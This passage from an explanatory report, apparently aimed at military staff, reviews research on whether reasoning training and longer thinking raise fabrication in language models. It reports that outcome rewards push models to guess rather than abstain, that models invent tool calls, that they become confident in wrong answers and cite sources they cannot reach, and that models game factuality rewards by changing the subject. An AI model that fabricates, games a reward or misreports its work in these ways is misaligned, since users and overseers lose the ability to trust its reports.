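Whether fabrication rises depends on both how many questions a model attempts and how many it gets right. Suppose an ordinary model attempts 80 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right and 20 wrong. If reasoning training leads it to attempt all 100, it will give fewer wrong answers only if it gets more than 80 right. An improvement that large is plausible for time-and-distance calculations but very unlikely for questions about the careers of little-known colonels.

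### What happened to models that developers trained to reason

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison, pairing 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. Each pair was tested on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of about 18,000 general-knowledge questions. Accuracy rose or fell depending on how the reasoning model was trained. In the table, fine-tuning means training on written examples of reasoning, and the changes are in percentage points.

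| Recipe | Pairs | Change in accuracy on SimpleQA | Change in accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only, mostly distillation | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models trained with the full recipe improved on both tests. Yao and colleagues say flagship commercial models usually use this recipe, so the top row is probably the best guide to the models on GenAI.mil. If outcome rewards were enough to damage recall, these four models should have got worse too.

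The study measured only accuracy, though, so its results don't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. Accuracy fell most, from 45.4 to 15.5 per cent, in MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, a small model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Some of that fall may not be due to invention. In a similar model, DeepMath-Zero, about 18 per cent of the failures on SimpleQA involved repeating the same flawed thought, and in one published example the model looped until it ran out of space and never answered.

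Calibration provides better evidence of a problem. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times, took the share of matching answers as the model's confidence, and compared it with how often the answer was right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew in the three models they tested from the bottom two rows, most of all in Qwen3-14B, where it rose from 0.110 to 0.183. It shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full recipe. The paper also reports that the three models partly lost internal information about their own uncertainty, but nine of the ten figures in its table of results are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so they may not be a separate measurement.

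Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, attribute the increase in fabrication to outcome rewards for three reasons. First, rewards are rare on hard problems. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts about 92 per cent of the time, so training gets no signal from most groups of attempts and a sudden large one from the rest. Second, the model must keep varying its outputs to find rewarded ones, which raises the chance of unsupported statements. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always scores zero, so the rewards do nothing to change it. This last reason explains the persistence of errors better than their increase, since a model that always abstained would be stuck in the same way.

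In these measurements, reasoning models did worse than their counterparts more often than they did better. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 gave truthful answers to 53.0 per cent of the questions and the reasoning model R1 to 45.2 per cent. Five other reasoning models also did worse than their counterparts, but four of those were distilled models, to which a theory about rewards applies only indirectly. Some of the distilled models' scores are also too low for ignorance to explain. HaluEval, another test, asks a model which of two answers is correct, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The distilled Qwen 7B model scored 11.6 per cent, probably in part because it sometimes failed to give a usable answer.

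The same paper contains a counterexample. OpenAI's o1 beat the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests, including by 62.4 to 59.0 per cent on TruthfulQA and 70.2 to 62.6 per cent on HaluEval.

Long answers provide the clearest evidence against the early reasoning models. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used six sets of prompts that call for detailed answers, split each answer into claims and checked the claims against web searches. The searches supported 55.0 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's claims and 44.7 per cent of R1's. They supported 51.4 per cent of claims from Qwen 2.5 32B and 38.3 per cent from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer. On biographies, they supported 26.5 per cent of Qwen 2.5's claims and 15.5 per cent of QwQ's.

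QwQ's answers contained more supported claims than its counterpart's (27.3 against 21.9 per answer), but also many more false ones. R1 made fewer supported claims and more false ones than its counterpart. When GPT-4o judged the answers for general helpfulness, it still preferred both reasoning models to their counterparts, choosing QwQ's answers in 68 per cent of comparisons.

Three studies compared V3 with R1, with apparently conflicting results. R1 was 4.7 points more accurate on SimpleQA, 7.8 points less truthful on TruthfulQA and 10.3 points less precise in long answers. More frequent guessing could produce this pattern, because correct guesses raise accuracy on SimpleQA and wrong ones lower the other two scores. But R1 also differs from V3 in its data, fine-tuning and rewards, any of which could have caused these differences.

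### Unanswerable questions and tools that do not exist

If rewards favour guessing, models should first become less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer and others lack essential information. The researchers created one group by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. A military staff equivalent would be asking how long a river crossing will take without giving the river's width.

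Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing information, and gave definite answers even when their reasoning traces included doubts. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough for a difference of this size, unless it made more errors on long reasoning answers.

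Both of these models learned to reason from written traces, so the 24 per cent figure is weak evidence about the effect of outcome rewards. A smaller part of the study is more relevant because it uses Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy) after each stage of training. Training as a whole made the model abstain more often when it should, except on questions with missing context. But the final stage, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong check, made it abstain less. The checkpoints before and after that stage share all earlier training, so comparing them gives better evidence for the second step of the argument than comparing finished models. The results also show that other stages of training can increase abstention.

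Models that abstain less after reasoning training may still be able to detect unsolvable problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones and still fail to abstain. If that holds generally, developers could restore abstention without teaching the models new facts.

The most direct claim that reasoning training causes fabrication concerns tools, such as a search function or a database query. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks with no tools or only irrelevant ones, and recorded whether they invented a tool call anyway. As reinforcement learning progressed, invented calls increased in proportion to task performance, even when the training used only mathematics. They also increased with fine-tuning, and when the researchers switched a model from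 direct answers to step-by-step thinking. Attempts to reduce them through better prompts and further training made the models less useful.

This is a serious result for staff estimates, but it is weaker evidence about false facts. A model that calls a missing tool is attempting something impossible. Training might make it do this more often by making it more inclined to act, without making it more likely to misstate facts such as the details of a colonel's career. The researchers conclude that current methods "inherently amplify" invented tool use, but tests of particular models and methods can't establish that.

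### The matched test

Yu and colleagues object that none of this isolates reasoning as the cause. They gathered 58 sources that might bear on the question, 34 from their survey of 312 papers and reports and 24 from elsewhere. None shows that a single specified intervention improved reasoning while reducing factual reliability under matched conditions.

Their test compares a model that received the intervention with a control that did not. Let Δ*R* be the resulting change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, both on scales where higher is better. Before the experiment, the researchers choose the smallest gain *r* and the smallest loss *f* that would matter. Then:

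*D* = 1 if Δ*R* > *r* and Δ*F* < −*f*, and *D* = 0 otherwise

A value of 1 means that reasoning improved and reliability fell, each by more than its margin. This is statistically established only if the whole joint confidence region for the two changes lies beyond both margins. In a training experiment, a fair comparison also requires that both models start from the same base, differ in training only by the intervention, and face the same questions and graders.

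| Study | What it compares | Condition it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Released reasoning models and their counterparts | Data, rewards and training methods vary together; no separate measure of reasoning ability |
| Chen and colleagues | R1 with V3, QwQ with Qwen 2.5 | The models differ in more than reasoning, and their answers differ in detail |
| Li and Ng | Training pipelines with different rewards | Training for reasoning and training for factuality change together |
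| Kirichenko and colleagues | Models before and after reasoning training | No control with the same amount of other training; measures abstention, which is only part of reliability |
| Yin and colleagues | Models with increasing amounts of reasoning training | Measures invented tool calls, which are failures of action rather than of fact |

The first three verdicts come from the survey. Its table of leading candidates omits AbstentionBench, so the fourth row applies the survey's conditions to that study. The fifth verdict relies on the survey's classification of tool experiments as evidence about actions. That classification matters less to a military staff, because a false report of completed work is also a fabrication to them. If the definition of reliability included such reports, *The Reasoning Trap* would come closest to passing.

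The objection is strong against the claim that reasoning itself makes models less truthful, but it doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless. Yu and colleagues state that a failure to meet their criterion leaves the trade-off unresolved, and they rate the narrower idea that rewards favour answering as supported by several compatible findings. No source qualified even when they dropped the requirements for thresholds and reported uncertainty, so the gap isn't just a matter of missing statistics.

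The survey's test is also stricter than a buyer needs. A model that fabricates more than its predecessor but reasons no better would not meet it, because Δ*R* would be too small, yet no intelligence section would want that model. An armed force choosing between two products can act on a difference in fabrication without knowing its cause. The cause matters more when the force asks a developer to fix the problem.

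### Training that rewards facts

If the scoring causes the fabrication, changing it should help. Li and Ng kept the reward for a right final answer and added a score for each sentence of the reasoning trace. A checking model compares the sentence with supplied evidence and gives +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training then encourages supported sentences and discourages contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer is right.

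They trained a small Qwen model this way on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions. Its score rose from 48 to 83 per cent on HaluEval and from 35.7 to 75.5 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A version trained on the same material with only the answer reward did worse on both tests. This is good evidence that it matters what the reward covers. However, the factuality reward also added a second model's checks against evidence, so the better result could come partly from that extra information.

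Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers is harder, because a model can score well by writing very little or by changing the subject. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, that share rose by almost 25 percentage points, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5 per cent of the time. Adding a reward for relevance and general quality largely solved this. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0 to 68.1 per cent, the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23 per cent, and the judge preferred the new answers slightly more than half the time.

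That model writes a reasoning trace before every answer, and it is far more reliable than the non-reasoning model it started from, so reasoning doesn't have to increase fabrication. It is less clear whether the reasoning contributed to the improvement, because the main results don't include a model trained with the same reward to answer without reasoning first.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this more closely. It uses Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Its method, MARGO, has the model attempt each training question eight times, six with a trace and two without, and compares all eight attempts with one another. A right answer earns +1 and anything else −1, apart from a tiny bonus for correct formatting.

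Suppose both direct answers are right but only two of the six attempts with a trace are. The average reward for those six is −0.33, so each wrong attempt falls 0.67 below it. Including the direct answers raises the average to zero, so each wrong attempt falls a full point below it. Training thus discourages wrong reasoning more strongly when the model could have answered correctly without it. When reasoning helps, the direct answers lower the average, so training reinforces correct reasoning more strongly.

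The table shows average accuracy on six sets of factual questions.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, direct answers | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, direct answers | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| None, answers with a trace | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, answers with a trace | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| MARGO | 25.5% | 29.6% |

Training with MARGO raised scores two to three points above those of the untrained models answering with a reasoning trace, and mathematics scores also rose slightly. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, with the same basic reward, gained less than one point, so MARGO's comparison between reasoning and direct answers seems to account for most of the difference. The choice of questions also mattered. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained on questions where one mode did clearly better than the other. When they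 trained the smaller model on random questions instead, its average stayed at about 22.9 per cent.

These gains suggest that some reasoning errors occur when the trace leads the model away from a correct answer, and that training can reduce them. They are also some evidence against the simple version of the reward argument, because ordinary right-or-wrong training on factual questions raised accuracy a little in both modes. They do not test the argument about abstention, because MARGO gives "I don't know" the same −1 as a false answer, and a more accurate model may still guess as readily as before.

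A remedy that reduces fabrication does not show what caused it. Rewarding supported claims would probably help whether the fabrication came from outcome rewards, poor fine-tuning data or the first stage of training. Finding the cause requires varying the suspected factor while holding the others constant.

### A matched test on staff packets

A defence ministry could run such an experiment with an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to modify. It would train two copies of the same base model on the same problems for the same number of steps. One copy would learn to write a reasoning trace before answering and the other to answer directly, with the same right-or-wrong reward for both. Training a second pair with points deducted for wrong answers would show how much the result depends on the reward.

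Each test item would be a packet containing an extract from an order, several patrol reports and a question. Some packets should lack the information needed to answer, to give the models a reason to abstain. Both models would get every packet. Officers would then mark whether each answer contains a fabrication, without knowing which model wrote it. They should record abstentions separately, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

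Because both models answer the same packets, the results come in pairs. Suppose the true pattern is this:

| | Reasoning model: no fabrication | Reasoning model: fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Control: no fabrication | 70% | 10% |
| Control: fabrication | 5% | 15% |

The reasoning model does worse on 10 per cent of the packets and better on 5 per cent, so fabrication rises from 20 to 25 per cent. The packets on which the models agree carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the other 15 per cent. Let *s* be the share of packets on which the models differ (0.15) and *d* the difference between worse and better (0.05). For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists, the number of packets is:

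*n* = [1.96 × √*s* + 0.842 × √(*s* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

*n* = [1.96 × √0.15 + 0.842 × √0.1475]² / 0.0025

*n* = (0.759 + 0.323)² / 0.0025 ≈ 469

With 469 packets, the ministry should expect the reasoning model to do worse on about 47 and better on about 23. If it gave the two models different packets, it would need about 1,094 packets per model to detect the same rise from 20 to 25 per cent.

The assumed 15 per cent is a guess, but a plausible one. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with and without a reasoning trace on TriviaQA, the two modes differed in correctness on about 19 per cent of questions. Reasoning improved accuracy on that test, correcting the answer to 11.7 per cent of questions and spoiling it on 7.5 per cent, so a ministry should use a two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction.

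The 469 packets are only for testing whether reliability fell, with no minimum margin. If the ministry decided in advance that a loss of up to two points would not matter, it would need nearly 1,300 packets to show that a true loss of five points exceeded that margin. The full matched test also requires a gain in reasoning, measured on separate problems. Two independent tests with 80 per cent power each would both succeed only 64 per cent of the time. For both to succeed 80 per cent of the time, each needs about 89 per cent power, which takes roughly 615 packets for the reliability test with no margin.

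Packets from the same exercise share units, terrain and authors, so 469 packets from three exercises contain less information than 469 unrelated ones. Training also involves chance, so a second run from the same base can produce a somewhat different model. Because the experiment used one run of each kind, it compares only two particular models. The ministry would have to repeat the training several times before drawing conclusions about the method.

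Commercial developers rarely give customers the checkpoints from before and after reasoning training. A staff can still run two finished products on the same packets to learn which one fabricates less on the staff's tasks, but not why they differ.

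## Whether more thinking before an answer helps

Staff who can't get a developer's checkpoints can still change how long a finished model thinks. Users of Grok for Government do this when they pick a fast or expert mode, and an administrator can do it for everyone. Comparing one model's answers after shorter and longer thinking better isolates the effect of thinking than comparing o1 with o3 or V3 with R1, because the model's training stays the same. Any difference in the answers must come from the thinking, or from prompts and settings that change with it.

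More thinking could reduce or increase fabrication. A longer reasoning trace gives the model more chances to find a fact that a quick answer would miss and to notice a mistake. It also contains more claims, so it is more likely to include a false one. If 5 per cent of recalled facts are false and the errors are independent, a trace with ten facts has a 40 per cent chance of containing a false one, and a trace with thirty has a 79 per cent chance. An early mistake, such as placing a colonel in an airborne division, could then affect everything the model recalls about that officer's career. But the model can also drop or correct a false claim before it answers, so these percentages don't measure how often the answer is wrong.

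### How thinking recovers a fact

A question such as which staff college an officer attended has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but can't retrieve. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to that fact in the article. They then checked whether the model could recall the fact without that passage by asking four differently worded questions, with thinking on and off.

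GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered without thinking first. Thinking let models built for it recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored.

The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20.1 points on facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 11.3 points on facts from the most-visited fifth. It also helped more with questions that reverse the order of the source. For example, if the source sentence is "Colonel X commands the 12th Brigade", the reversed question is "Who commands the 12th Brigade?" Filling in an order of battle involves many such questions, so thinking should help with that task if the facts were in the training data. The study left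 unattempted answers out of its scores, so its results can't show whether thinking makes a model guess more.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two mechanisms by which thinking helps, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent without thinking and 27.9 per cent with real traces. Filler therefore produced about three quarters of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. More filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), after which performance declined.

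The other mechanism is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it the related facts from its trace, leaving out any that gave away the answer. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking, measured over many attempts at each question, to such facts. A false fact recalled during thinking could lead the model to a wrong answer in the same way.

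### False facts inside the trace

To measure the damage from false facts in reasoning traces, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 traces for each question and used a model with web search to check every fact in them. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4 per cent of the traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. On simpler template questions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

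Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. Traces with a false fact still tended to do worse, with a fitted line whose slope was about 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference. This evidence is weaker than the slope suggests, because some groups contained as few as ten traces, and chance variation in small groups flattens such a line even when there is no effect. Yu and colleagues add that the researchers observed the false facts and did not insert them. A trace may contain a false fact and end in a wrong answer because the model was struggling with the question throughout.

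A simulation in the same study suggests that the average effect is modest. Choosing only traces that recalled some facts raised accuracy on the SimpleQA questions from 27.9 to 30.2 per cent. Rejecting every trace with a false fact as well raised it to 31.3 per cent.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give an example of a model growing more confident in a wrong guess as it reasons. Asked when a researcher had received an honour, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b considered the question at low reasoning effort, then abstained. At high effort it moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, and mentioned an online list of recipients that it had no means of consulting.

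Across a sample of such errors, the wrong answer first appeared 46 per cent of the way through the trace at low effort and 17 per cent of the way through at high effort. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of confirmation bias. However, the model's high-effort traces were on average more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more text than at low effort. The high-effort traces also had more text after the wrong answer, in which the model kept returning to it.

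There is little direct evidence that models reuse their errors. Yu and colleagues found such reuse in only one setting, an attack that planted forged reasoning in a model's stored memory. A proper test would insert true, unsupported and refuted statements into otherwise identical reasoning traces and count how often each kind reaches the answer.

### Switching thinking on

Zhao and colleagues ran several models on 800 SimpleQA questions with thinking off and on. Each table cell gives the figure without thinking, then with it. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

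| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 62% → 64% |
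| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 95% → 90% |

A buyer who looked only at accuracy would be misled. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by about ten points, but its wrong answers rose by 19 points. Both increased because the model answered far more often, and about 70 per cent of its answers were wrong in either mode. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell by 47 points because it started to abstain, while its accuracy barely moved.

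GPT-5 is the best case in the table, because it answered more questions and got a much smaller share of them wrong. Readers need all three figures (right, wrong and unanswered) to tell whether a model has improved or is only answering more or fewer questions.

Results from newer models suggest that thinking has a smaller effect on a different kind of task. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models against a simulated grid world where the truth is fully known, so it measures something other than recall. On its hardest settings, thinking lowered the hallucination rate from 19.5 to 17.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0 to 17.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet did better with thinking in seven of the twelve settings and worse in four.

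### Raising the effort further

More thinking on top of that improves recall much less. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of thinking in 14 models from 2025 on SimpleQA and two other question sets. They adjusted the effort setting or the thinking-token budget where a model had one, and for the rest they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. They told most models to answer only if they were sure.

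More thinking didn't consistently raise accuracy for most of the models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort, but its accuracy was almost the same. Several models also gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a distilled Qwen model.

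Willingness to answer explains most of these changes. In 95 per cent of the cases where gpt-oss-20b gave a wrong answer at high effort but not at low effort, it had abstained at low effort. When Grok-3 mini avoided an error by thinking longer, it abstained in 93 per cent of cases and found the right answer in 7 per cent.

The Gemini 2.5 models, by contrast, did become more accurate with a larger reasoning budget. The smallest budgets cut off their reasoning before it was finished. When asked about the amount of a bail bond, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out of budget and replied that it did not know. With twice the budget, it finished its reasoning and confidently gave a wrong figure. An administrator who sets a very low budget may therefore see fewer fabrications because the model runs out of budget before it reaches an answer, even though its judgment has not improved.

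The instruction to abstain seems to matter more than the effort setting. Without it, more than 70 per cent of the answers from o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA were wrong, as were more than 90 per cent of Qwen3-8B's. With it, Qwen3-8B got about 30 per cent wrong. The same wording was too strong for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused over 80 per cent of the questions, so the researchers had to drop it for those two models.

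A mathematical argument supports the limit on recall. Let *A* be the true answer to a question, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes while thinking and *R* its final answer. Without outside sources, *T* depends only on the question and the model, and *R* depends only on the question and *T*. Writing *I* for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another once the question is known:

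*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

Thinking can bring out what the model contains but can't add to it. Zhao and colleagues then derive a minimum failure rate for questions with *m* equally likely answers:

Probability of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + log 2) / log *m*

Suppose a colonel's deputy could be any of 1,000 officers and the training data contains no trace of the appointment. The model then has no information about who the deputy is, so the theorem implies it will fail at least 90 per cent of the time, however long it thinks. This bound is loose, since random guessing would fail 99.9 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't determine whether the model fails by abstaining or by inventing a name. It is consistent with the results of Calderon and colleagues, because most of the facts they recovered were already in the model.

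More thinking helps when the model can consult outside sources. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that require hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points. A staff that has connected its model to its own files has a better reason to use high reasoning effort than one that relies on the model's memory.

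In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the computing time differently, asking each question up to 15 times and taking the most common reply. This reduced wrong answers in all five models tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and about 5 for o3-mini. Most of the reduction again came from abstention.

The way a model thinks matters too. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models recalled facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, although such models don't need that instruction for mathematics or programming.

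### HalluHard and answers with citations

Staff products are longer than one-fact answers, and they cite sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to this kind of work, with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. A judging model then finds the source, reads the full text where it can and checks whether the source supports the claim.

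The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims whose source does not exist or does not support them, so a true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. For programming, the rate is the share of answers that contain an invented package or function. The judge agreed with human annotators 97 per cent of the time on whether a source was genuine and 88 per cent of the time on whether it supported the claim.

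On the legal questions, the only ones the table covers, thinking reduced the average rate from 71.8 to 64.8 per cent for GPT-5 and from 58.8 to 53.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. It made no real difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rate was 75.8 per cent without thinking and 76.8 per cent with it. Further increases in effort had a less consistent effect.

| Effort | GPT-5.2, hallucination rate | GPT-5.2, different sources cited | Claude Opus 4.5, hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, different sources cited |
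|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 647 | not tested | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 798 | 46.2% | 734 |
| Medium | 33.5% | 882 | 44.7% | 895 |
| High | 25.7% | 920 | 44.8% | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2 got most of the improvement at low effort. The worse result at medium effort may be partly due to chance, because the claims came from only 100 conversations and claims in the same conversation tend to share errors. Effort made little difference for Opus.

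Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer and more detailed answers at higher effort, which gives them more to get wrong. The rate of unsupported claims doesn't fully reflect this, because the test samples at most five claims from each answer. If an answer grows from ten claims to fifteen at a constant rate of 45 per cent, the number of unsupported claims rises from about 4.5 to nearly 7. A staff that wants the benefit of high effort should probably limit the length of the answer.

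Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, so an analyst who finds a false citation is safer asking the next question in a new conversation.

Web search made more difference than thinking. It cut the average rate for Opus 4.5 from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent, and the rate for GPT-5.2 with thinking from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent. On the research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2's bad references from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent of claims, but the cited source still did not support the content of 51.6 per cent of claims. These models were current at the start of 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

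In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the models abstained more often when asked about works of art and papers that did not exist than about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain just enough about a real but obscure subject to make a guess worthwhile. A staff that tests a model with invented officers will therefore probably underestimate how much it fabricates about real, obscure ones.

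Thinking affected abstention differently across models. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with it, while the DeepSeek model showed the opposite trend. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that reasoning training made two models abstain less, so these results are not a safe guide to how an untested product will behave.

### Choosing a setting from published scores

Artificial Analysis publishes AA-Omniscience scores for some current models at several effort settings. For Claude Fable 5.2 on version 1.1, the share of wrong answers is again the accuracy minus the net score.

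| Fable 5.2 setting | Right | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | about 13% | about 57% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | about 13% | about 59% |
| Max | 79% | 67 | about 12% | about 57% |

From high to max, Fable gains about two right answers per hundred questions and probably gives no more wrong ones. The published scores are rounded, so the share of wrong answers could have risen or fallen by a point or two. The hallucination rate doesn't show this small improvement.

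By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's net score on the older question set fell slightly with more effort, from 44 at high to 43 at extra high, according to Artificial Analysis. The net score doesn't show whether Astra gave more wrong answers or fewer right ones. If its right answers rose slightly with effort, as Fable's did, its wrong answers must have risen by more. The extra effort would then be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less harm than a right one did good.

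A rising hallucination rate doesn't always count against more effort, however. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4 per cent at medium effort. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model with that rate gets 55 questions in a hundred right, and that higher effort raises this to 64 while tripling the rate to 12 per cent. The rates apply only to the other 45 and 36 questions:

Wrong at medium effort = 0.04 × 45 = 1.8

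Wrong at high effort = 0.12 × 36 = 4.3

At higher effort, the model gives nine more right answers for about 2.5 more wrong ones. Higher effort is therefore better unless a wrong answer does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a right one does good (9 divided by 2.5). An analyst collecting leads to check would choose higher effort, but one filling in a target's details from memory should not.

A single default effort level for a whole headquarters is therefore hard to justify. Astra's scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which covers many kinds of work besides recall, improve with each step up in effort, but the cost per task rises from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at max. An administrator who chose max for everyone would pay about four times as much as at low effort, and might get slightly worse results than at high for questions answered from memory.

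## Claims added to the documents a model was given

Connecting a model to the staff's own files removes much of the need for recall, which produced false facts in the earlier tests. The model can still add claims that the files don't contain. In the river-crossing example, three patrols reported tanks without giving a number, and the model's summary listed nine.

### Support, truth and judgment

A document supports a claim if a careful reader with no other information would have to accept the claim, assuming the document is true. Yu and colleagues call this source faithfulness and distinguish it from factuality, which is whether the claim is correct. A summary that repeats a patrol's miscount is faithful but false. If the model adds from memory that the enemy brigade has a tank battalion, the addition is unfaithful even if it is correct.

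Even a true addition does harm, because readers assume that everything in a summary came from the reports. An analyst who already believed that the brigade had tanks would take an added sentence saying so as a patrol's confirmation, when the model had only repeated the same background knowledge.

Suppose the packet has one relevant line, in which a patrol reports that the only bridge on a supply route was damaged on 4 June. A model's summary might include any of these sentences:

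| Sentence | Status | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge was damaged. | Supported | Keep it, with the date and the patrol's report as source |
| The route is probably closed. | Judgment | Label it as a judgment and give the basis |
| The route is closed. | Fabricated: a guess stated as fact | Delete it or rewrite it as a labelled judgment |
| Engineers confirmed the closure. | Fabricated: an invented event and source | Delete it |

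"The route is probably closed" is a sensible inference, but it assumes that the damage is bad enough to stop traffic and that vehicles have no way round. The word "probably" is not enough to mark it as the writer's inference, since a reader could think that the patrol itself considered the route probably closed. A better version would be "We judge that the route is probably closed, because a patrol reported damage to its only bridge; we have no report on how bad the damage is." This also separates information, assumption and judgment, as Directive 203 requires.

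"The route is closed" omits one word, and the omission removes any reason to send someone to look. The claim may be true, but the evidence in the packet doesn't establish it. "Engineers confirmed the closure" is worse because it reports a check that nobody made, and adding a label would not make it accurate. Nothing in the packet suggests that engineers went near the bridge.

Even the supported sentence needs care with tense. In a summary written on 20 June, "the bridge is damaged" implies that nobody has repaired it since.

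### How Vectara counts additions

The best-known test for claims that a model adds to a document comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents. Vectara gives a model a passage and asks for a factual summary. The current prompt limits the summary to a fifth of the passage's length and tells the model to use only the passage: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A model that cannot summarise the passage is supposed to reply that it is unable to.

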